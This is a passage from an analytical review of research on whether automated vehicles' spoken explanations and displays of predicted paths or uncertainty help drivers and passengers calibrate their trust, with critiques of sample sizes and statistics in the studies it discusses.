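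| Groups that had a malfunction | Trust before it (1 to 7) | Just after it | At the next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, no advance information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, advance information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell after a malfunction but recovered almost immediately. By the last overtaking manoeuvre of the first experiment, people who had seen the car fail rated their trust in it 5.99, compared with 5.72 for those who had not. The difference was not significant. Trust barely fell in the group given advance information, which Kraus and colleagues regard as a benefit of transparency.

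It is less clear that this was good calibration. Before the main drive, people who had learned about the weakness trusted the car about as much as those who had not (5.19 and 5.33), so neither the warning nor the malfunction noticeably reduced their trust. If people learned anything new from the warning about how often the car fails, their trust should have changed at one of these points. But the car stopped safely each time, so people also learned that it could handle its own faults.

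The comparison is also statistically weak. The two groups in the lower rows had only 11 and 12 members, and the researchers tested each group's dip separately. Finding a significant dip in only one group does not show that the dips differed.

*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) came closer to testing whether trust is calibrated, because it varied both the style and the accuracy of the explanations. Thirty people drove a simulated car that sometimes asked them to take over, and a small humanoid robot gave the explanations. Everything the robot told half of them was true, but for the other half, one in three pieces of information about an event was false.

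On the first drive, the robot told drivers what was happening and why. On the second, it told them only what was happening, and they could ask for more, but nine of the 30 drivers never asked.

Trust scores on the questionnaire did not differ significantly with accuracy or style. But drivers took an average of 2.45 seconds to take over when the robot was sometimes wrong, compared with 1.54 seconds when it was always right. At 130 km/h, the highest speed limit on the course, a car travels about 33 metres in the additional time. Taylor and colleagues think drivers needed the extra time to check the robot's claims against the road. That caution may have been justified, but it left drivers less time to deal with the hazard.

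When the robot gave full explanations, drivers complied with takeover requests about equally often whether or not it was reliable. When it gave reasons only when asked, drivers with the unreliable robot complied less. Taylor and colleagues infer that full explanations kept people from matching their trust to the robot's reliability.

This inference depends on very few events, since drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests. The published statistics correspond to three refusals with the unreliable robot and two with the reliable one on the first drive, then four with the unreliable robot and none with the reliable one on the second. An exact test of four drivers out of 15 against none gives a *p*-value of about 0.10, not the 0.035 in the paper. The order of the drives was also fixed, so practice may explain part of the change.

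A refusal is not clear evidence of distrust either. A driver who refused left the car in control, and the simulated car avoided the obstacle by itself. A driver who distrusted the robot but trusted the car would refuse, while one who distrusted both might take over at once.

Some evidence from outside driving suggests that explanations can persuade people when they should be sceptical. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1996 target-recognition experiment by Entin and Entin, in which more information from an automated assistant led to the best performance when the assistant was reliable and the worst when it was not. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw more of a model's workings became worse at detecting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in. The driving experiments are too small to confirm or rule out this danger, and none clearly shows that explanations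 make people's trust match a vehicle's reliability.

### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) changed only the accuracy of a simulated car's explanations and kept its driving the same. In an online study, 232 people watched videos of nine driving situations, each in three versions. The videos lasted 10 to 30 seconds. In the first version, the car gave a correct explanation, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". In the second it gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and in the third it also gave the wrong action, "Merging right".

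| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather rely on the car than drive | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the car's driving fell by almost half between the first and last columns, although the driving was the same. When an explanation named the wrong action, confidence was about 0.45 points lower if that action would have caused an accident than if it would not have.

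Kaufman and colleagues found this loss of confidence surprising, but it may be rational. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misidentified the pedestrian, and in Tempe repeated misidentification led to a death. Whether the loss of confidence is justified depends on whether the explanation is faithful. An error in the announcement is a warning about the driving if both come from the same calculation, but it may be weak evidence of how well the car drives if a separate component writes the text.

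The experiment had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether correct explanations raised trust compared with giving none. People also saw both correct and incorrect versions of the same situation, which made the errors easier to notice than they would be on an ordinary ride. A passenger reading a book, for example, might never notice that the "cyclist" in an explanation was actually a pedestrian.

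*A transparency paradox?*, by Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), examines less serious errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus. Wearing a virtual reality headset, 39 people went on simulated drives in a car that explained its actions. The explanations were either specific, naming the road users involved, or too vague to show whether the car had misidentified something.

Passengers grew more anxious when specific explanations exposed many such errors. Vague explanations hid every error, but they did not make passengers feel safer than specific explanations that exposed few errors. The experiment therefore gives companies little reason to keep explanations vague to reassure passengers.

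Vague explanations also make it hard for passengers to calibrate their trust, because they sound the same whether the car recognises everything around it or almost nothing. Specific explanations give passengers something to react to, though they may overreact. For example, a passenger may become anxious after learning that the car mistook a van for a bus, even though this usually has no effect on the driving. Omeiza and colleagues suggest giving the details to developers and remote operators, and adapting what passengers hear to their needs.

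### What riders in real robotaxis go by

All of these experiments used simulators or videos, and Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96 papers. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), people who had ridden in robotaxis said their trust depended on their own rides, the absence of bad news, the weather, government oversight and their knowledge of the technology. One rider trusted the car less in the rain because they expected water to affect its cameras and sensors.

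The study didn't test explanations, but it shows that many other things also affect riders' trust. Some of these influences probably help calibration. Riders have good reason to trust the vehicle less in the rain if its sensors work less well then, and those who relied on regulators and step-by-step testing were using the "trust by proxy" that Jacovi and colleagues describe.

Riders learn much less about a car's safety from their own trips than they feel they do. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, someone who rides 1,000 miles a year has about a 0.07% chance of being in one each year. If the cars crashed ten times as often, the chance would still be below 0.7%. In either case, more than 99% of riders would go the year without an injury crash, and their trust would probably grow by similar amounts.

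An explanation could help passengers trust a car the right amount if it revealed near misses or doubtful predictions that they would not otherwise notice. But if one car crashes ten times as often as another, its explanations could be just as fluent. Passengers therefore need evidence that a car's explanations become less reassuring when it performs worse.

### From these experiments to a car that predicts

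The small samples matter more for calibration than for average trust, because a calibration study has to detect a difference between two differences. In the invented example at the start of this section, explanations reduced the gap in trust between the cars from 1.0 to 0.2, a change of 0.8. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, roughly as in Kraus and colleagues' experiments, and that four separate groups of 12 people each rate one combination of car and explanation. The standard error of the change in the gap is then:

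2 / √12 ≈ 0.58

In a study of 48 people, the gap would have to change by about 1.2 points to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss a change of 0.8. To detect a change of 0.8 four times out of five, researchers would need about 50 people per group, or 200 in total. Testing the same people in several conditions can reduce this number, but then the order of the conditions can affect the results.

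The participants were also mostly young. Koo's participants were students aged 18 to 27, and the average age was about 24 in Kaufman's sample and 25 in Taylor's. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car agent should speak, summarises studies in which perceived risk, timing, culture, correctness and the difficulty of the driving affected how people judged explanations. A result from one simulator in Michigan or California may not hold for an older driver on an icy road in Norway.

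Researchers wrote nearly all of the explanations themselves. This lets them control what people hear, but we can't tell from them what a real driving model would produce. Omeiza and colleagues generated explanations from a tree-based model, which selects the road users that mattered most to its prediction of the car's action. When the model predicted the wrong action, their system used rules instead. It could detect these errors because the simulator supplied the true action, which a car in traffic would not have. The researchers then edited the wording and timing of the explanations.

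Failures were also far more frequent in these experiments than they are on the road. When every third piece of information contains a false statement, people have many chances to adjust their trust within a few minutes. If a predictor fails dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, most drivers will not see it happen. They may also tire of correct explanations and stop listening before one that would reveal a failure.

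The biggest gap for motion prediction is that the explanations mostly described things people could see, such as a pedestrian crossing or a blocked road, rather than forecasts of what might happen next. If the vehicle announces "Slowing down, that car may pull out" and the car stays where it is, a passenger can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the vehicle was sensibly cautious. The announcement also doesn't show whether the predicted probability was right. Visual displays of predicted paths or uncertainty might make forecasts easier to judge.

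### Should cars explain themselves anyway?

One argument for explanations is that they make the ride more comfortable, whether or not they improve the calibration of trust. In the *What's Happening* survey, 21 of 30 people felt uneasy when they could not understand what an automated vehicle was doing. Such comfort is harmless in a driverless taxi but risky in a car that needs the driver to stay attentive.

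Evidence is mixed on whether explanations make people more comfortable. Koo's 2016 study found that people were less anxious when they received explanations in advance, Du and colleagues found no significant difference, and Omeiza and colleagues found more anxiety when explanations exposed errors. Omeiza and colleagues also cite research in which placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but convey no information, had similar positive effects to real ones. A company that aimed only for comfort would have little incentive to make its explanations true.

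Accountability is a better reason to insist on faithful explanations. Omeiza and colleagues point out that developers could use a log of explanations, matched to the driving scenes, to improve the perception system, and that remote operators could learn when to take control. The log can be useful without increasing passengers' trust in the car, but only if the explanations are faithful.

Some also argue that people have a right to know why a machine acted as it did when their lives depend on it. Omeiza and colleagues cite Article 12 of the EU's data protection law (GDPR) as one of the rules that explanations could help meet. That article governs how organisations communicate with people about their personal data, so it is a weak basis for a duty to explain why a car braked. The moral argument is stronger. If a passenger would refuse to ride in a car that often misidentifies cyclists, she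 has an interest in knowing that her car does so, even if the news makes her anxious.

Blind and low-vision passengers have a particularly good claim to explanations. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), such passengers said that trusting strangers and taxi drivers was part of everyday life. One said that if you can't see the driver, the car "might as well be driverless". They still wanted to know what the car was doing, and the researchers conclude that timely explanations and consistent behaviour are critical to keeping their confidence.

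When a car stops suddenly for a pedestrian, a sighted passenger can see why. A spoken explanation gives a blind passenger the same information, which is useful whether or not it changes their trust. But the people in Kaufman's experiment could catch a wrong explanation because they could see the road. A blind passenger usually can't check, so they might trust the car as much as before after an error that would make a sighted passenger doubt it.

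## Does showing predicted paths or uncertainty help people judge the vehicle?

Spoken explanations mostly describe what is already happening, but a screen can also show the vehicle's predictions. At the side road, for example, it could outline the waiting car, draw one line for the path the car may take and another for the vehicle's own plan, and use a colour or number to show the system's confidence.

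People can check some of these displays more easily than others. A passenger who looks up can see at once whether the outline contains a car. Checking a predicted path or the vehicle's plan takes a few seconds. A passenger can't check a confidence of 97% from one encounter, because the other car either pulls out or stays where it is.

Tesla already shows drivers a picture of what its software detects around the car. *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (Häuslschmid, von Bülow and colleagues, 2017) compared a miniature traffic scene modelled on this display with a human-like chauffeur avatar and a plain display of the car's indicators. The miniature scene raised trust the most, but a car that drives badly could show a scene that looks just as good.

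### Warning drivers that the system is unsure

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, tested an uncertainty display on 34 people in a driving simulator. A Level 3 car drove them along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while they did a visual search task on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 m to 90 m. One group's display showed a beating heart and its rate, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen also turned red for half a second whenever the rate went up. In thick fog, the car then prompted the driver to take over, 7 seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

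| After the takeover request | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first steered, braked or accelerated | 2.09 s | 2.36 s (difference not significant) |

Time to collision is how long it would take two vehicles to hit each other if neither changed speed. Drivers with the display had a longer time to collision and swerved less, probably because they already knew more about the traffic around them, although they did not react significantly faster. The share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points in the last 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, compared with the 40 seconds before that. Drivers without the display hardly changed how much they looked at the road, even though they could see the same fog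 through the windscreen. Trust ratings fell as visibility dropped only among drivers with the display.

This is fairly good evidence that a warning can make drivers more attentive when they need to be. But Kunze and colleagues scripted the uncertainty, so the displayed heart rate depended only on visibility. It was highest for the 40 seconds before the drive's only failure, which made it a perfect warning. A real system's uncertainty estimate would sometimes rise too late or not at all.

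Two earlier experiments also found that such displays help drivers take over. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), some drivers saw a symbol of an uncertain-looking face when the situation was unclear. Compared with the other drivers, they had a longer time to collision when the automation failed, understood better that it could fail, and trusted it more. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show how well the automation could cope. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer but still took over faster than drivers who did not. They also trusted the automation less.

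Both displays improved takeovers, but trust rose in one experiment and fell in the other, which is another reason not to judge a display by average trust. Neither experiment tested uncertainty estimates from a learned motion predictor. Beller and colleagues, for instance, set the reliability of their simulated automation to high or low themselves.

### Showing what other road users will do

*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of display in an online study. The 216 participants watched a video of a drive through the busy city centre of Ulm, Germany, and imagined that the car was driving itself. The researchers divided them into eight groups, one for each combination of the displays, including no display.

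The detection display coloured in people, vehicles and signs. The prediction display put a circle above each pedestrian to show whether the system predicted that they would cross, predicted that they would stay on the pavement, or was uncertain. It also showed the paths of other vehicles as arrows that changed from blue to pink as the prediction became less certain. The planning display showed the car's own path with similar arrows. One neural network produced the detections and another produced the pedestrian predictions, but the researchers drew all the vehicle paths by hand.

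People who saw the predictions gave the car worse ratings:

| Average rating | With predictions | Without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 12.40 | 9.89 |
| Too much on the screen (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 2.53 |
| The car recognises all pedestrians perfectly (1 to 7) | 4.51 | 5.65 |
| The car recognises all vehicles perfectly (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 5.73 |
| Quality of steering (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 5.99 |

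The study had about 30 ratings and seven possible effects to test for each. If the displays had made no difference, about ten of those 210 tests would have been significant at the 5% level by chance. The result for steering (*p* = 0.03) could easily be a chance result of this kind. The results for clutter and for recognising pedestrians are much stronger.

Colley and colleagues take the lower ratings as a sign that people who saw no display trusted the car too much. The pedestrian network did make visible mistakes, and its output flickered, so viewers had some reason to be more sceptical. But there was no real automated car. The network only annotated a recorded drive, and its mistakes had no effect on how the car moved. Without a real level of reliability to compare the ratings with, nobody can tell whether the sceptical or the confident viewers' ratings were more accurate.

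A follow-up, *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023), used a real predictor for vehicles too. To choose a design, the researchers first used a simulated drive to test lines, double lines and cones, with and without colour and fading, on 280 people. None of the twelve designs significantly changed trust, perceived safety or workload compared with showing nothing. The researchers chose a coloured line, partly because earlier studies had used one. The abstract describes colour as the best way to convey uncertainty, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

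The researchers then showed 238 other people a nearly seven-minute video from a real road. A network that won the 2019 Argoverse forecasting challenge predicted the other vehicles' paths, and planning software calculated a path for the car itself. The video showed each path as a line that changed from blue near the vehicle to red further along, and the researchers told viewers that red meant low certainty. They do not explain whether the colours came from the network's uncertainty estimate or just from distance along the path.

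Viewers who saw the car's own plan trusted the car more than those who didn't, with an average of 3.71 out of 5 compared with 3.41. In the 2022 study, however, showing the plan lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11. The studies used different videos, drawings and sources for the paths, so it is hard to know why their results differ.

Showing the predicted paths of other vehicles had no significant effect on trust. It did raise ratings of the car's steering from 5.51 to 5.93 out of 7, and of its braking and acceleration from 5.24 to 5.67. But a human was driving the car in the video. The lines therefore made people think better of driving that the software had not done. (The abstract also reports a gain in perceived safety, but the tests found no significant difference.)

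The predictions were often inaccurate. On the Argoverse benchmark, the network had a miss rate of 63%, so its most probable path ended more than 2 metres from the vehicle's actual position in at least that share of cases. Yet people who saw the predicted paths rated the car's ability to predict other vehicles about the same as people who didn't. An error of a few metres along a lane is probably hard to notice in a video, especially when the viewer has to remember where the predicted path was three seconds earlier.

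### The paths that don't appear on the screen

The network produced six paths for every vehicle, but Colley and colleagues drew only the most probable one to avoid clutter. This hides what matters most at the side road, the chance that the waiting car will pull out. A predictor that puts this chance at 0.0005 would look identical on screen to one that gives the correct 0.03, because in both cases the car will most probably stay.

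Drawing every predicted path would not necessarily help people judge the vehicle. If the darkness of a line matched its probability, a path with a 3% chance would be almost invisible and hard to distinguish from one with a 0.05% chance. A designer could instead highlight any path that is both dangerous and likely enough to matter to the planner, but a dangerous path would not be highlighted if the predictor set its probability too low.

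### Information that drivers can check

In *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior* (Woide, Colley and colleagues, 2022), 28 people sat in a simulated Level 4 car that overtook a slower vehicle four times in fog. They could see only 50 metres ahead, but the car's radar had a longer range. The car always overtook safely, though the driver could cancel by pressing the brake. The manoeuvre was frightening to watch because, at 100 km/h, an oncoming car at the same speed would emerge from the fog less than a second before reaching them.

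Half of the drivers had a screen with a bird's-eye view of the road and any oncoming traffic beyond the fog. In each half, some drivers met oncoming cars and some didn't. Those who had the screen and met oncoming cars could check its accuracy by seeing whether the cars it showed soon appeared on the road. They cancelled 18% of the overtakes, compared with about 68% in the other three groups.

The screen helped only when drivers could see that it was right. When there were no oncoming cars, it showed an empty lane, and drivers couldn't tell whether the lane was clear or the radar had failed to detect a car. Trust was lowest among these drivers, even below that of drivers with no bird's-eye view.

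With seven people in each group, these figures are very uncertain. The 18% corresponds to five of 28 overtakes, and one or two unusually relaxed drivers could account for much of the difference. The combined effect of screen and traffic on cancellations was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). The radar was also never wrong. If it had missed a car on the fourth overtake, drivers might have accepted the overtake because the screen had been right the first three times.

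When a display shows another vehicle's predicted path, the driver soon sees whether the prediction was right. But most traffic is easy to predict. A driver who sees the system correctly predict that a hundred cars will go straight learns little about how well it will predict one that cuts in.

### Does trust settle at the right level with experience?

Most of these studies lasted a few minutes. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (2025), Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch two eight-minute city drives a day for three days. Coloured overlays showed what a network had detected, and icons above pedestrians showed whether a second network predicted they would cross. Viewers could see the networks' real mistakes, such as cyclists labelled as pedestrians and wrong predictions about who would cross.

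Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and people also felt safer. But everybody saw the overlays, so some or all of the increase may have come from getting used to the rides. As in the 2022 study, the networks only annotated recorded drives, so their mistakes had no consequences. Viewers who saw one mistake after another may have learned that such mistakes are harmless, although similar mistakes about a woman with a bicycle were fatal in Tempe.

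The study is also a limited test of uncertainty displays. The overlays revealed errors, but only the third pedestrian icon may have shown how confident the networks were. The paper describes that icon as "unsure" in one place and as an intention to cross in another. If viewers were also unclear about its meaning, they probably couldn't have used it to judge the system.

Participants had a practical request. They wanted the screen to show where the car itself was going, and they wanted a way to intervene.

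### A driver can act on a warning, but a passenger mostly can't

In a Level 3 car, a driver warned of low confidence can put the tablet down, look at the road and get ready to steer. This works best for uncertainty that lasts, as with fog or roadworks. The drivers in Kunze's experiment had 40 seconds of maximum uncertainty before the takeover request. Doubt about whether one car will pull out may last only a second or two. Kunze's drivers took about two seconds to make their first move, and the planner can slow the vehicle much sooner than that.

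The drivers in Woide's experiment had controls but didn't need them. The display helped by stopping them from interfering with a safe manoeuvre. A display that warned them of every doubtful forecast might have encouraged them to interfere.

A passenger in a driverless taxi has no wheel or pedals to use, so if the screen turns red because the car ahead may brake, they can only worry. For them, the display mainly provides comfort, and showing the car's own plan is probably more useful than showing how uncertain its predictions are. One participant in the 2023 study said the uncertainty colours made them doubt whether the car could drive at all.

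Remote assistants, who help driverless cars from a control room, haven't seen the situation develop and may have to decide quickly whether the car has interpreted it correctly. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles to Support Remote Assistant's Understanding* (2025) argues that showing detected objects may help them, but warns that badly chosen explanations can lead to over-trust and complacency. If the car has already stopped, an assistant, unlike a driver at 70 mph, has time to examine several predicted paths and their probabilities.

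### What the displays cost

A display takes attention away from the road. Before the takeover request, the drivers in Kunze's experiment spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat. They reported more effort than the other group and solved fewer search tasks, even in clear air. They particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues cite research in which drivers who monitored such a display for a long time began to miss changes. A strip of light at the edge of the driver's view or a vibrating seat could give the same warning without making drivers look at a screen.

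Taylor and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that extra information can also slow people down in an emergency, because they need time to take it in.

The displays can also cause needless alarm or unjustified confidence. In a 2022 study, viewers who saw flickering predictions also gave the car lower ratings for other abilities. In a 2023 study, smoother lines improved ratings of a human's driving. A manufacturer that wants people to feel safe therefore has an incentive to smooth out the flicker, hide the less likely paths and show a clean blue line. Colley and colleagues doubt that manufacturers would show customers displays that expose a system's weaknesses, and suggest using them online to teach the public instead.

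### When the predictor is confidently wrong

None of these experiments clearly used a motion predictor's own uncertainty to warn people and then tested what happened when the predictor gave a wrong prediction high confidence. This is the main gap in the research, and it matters because people may relax when a display shows high confidence.

Suppose that drivers without a display catch 70% of dangerous prediction errors in time. With a display, they catch 95% of the errors that come with a warning but only 40% of those that don't (all invented numbers). If the predictor flags a share *s* of its dangerous errors, drivers catch:

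0.95 · *s* + 0.40 · (1 − *s*)

With the display, drivers would catch more than the 70% of dangerous errors they catch without it only if the predictor flags more than about 55% of those errors (*s*). They would catch 84% if it flagged 80%, but only about 57% if it flagged 30%, in which case they would be safer without the display.

In Kunze's experiment, *s* was 100%, because the only failure came with the strongest warning. Real predictors' uncertainty estimates are much less reliable. For example, the uncertainty of Chugh and Dorn's motorway predictor was only weakly related to its error.

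How much drivers would relax is less certain. Helldin's drivers looked away from the road for longer when they had the bars, which suggests they relaxed. Kunze's drivers did not trust the car more than the other group did in clear air, and they kept glancing at the display. But they had just finished at least half an hour of practice that included several emergencies, and they might have behaved differently after a year of uneventful commuting.

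Researchers could test this safely by running a real predictor on recorded traffic and choosing scenes that cover every combination of high or low confidence and right or wrong predictions. They would show the videos with and without the display, stop each one before the outcome, and ask viewers whether they would take over. Colley and colleagues agree that a test of calibration has to compare different levels of capability, and they think their video method could do it.

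A test of how often a confident display leads people to miss an error would need far more errors than people meet on the road, or hardly any participants would encounter one. Participants would then probably be more alert than ordinary drivers, so the test would underestimate how often this happens.
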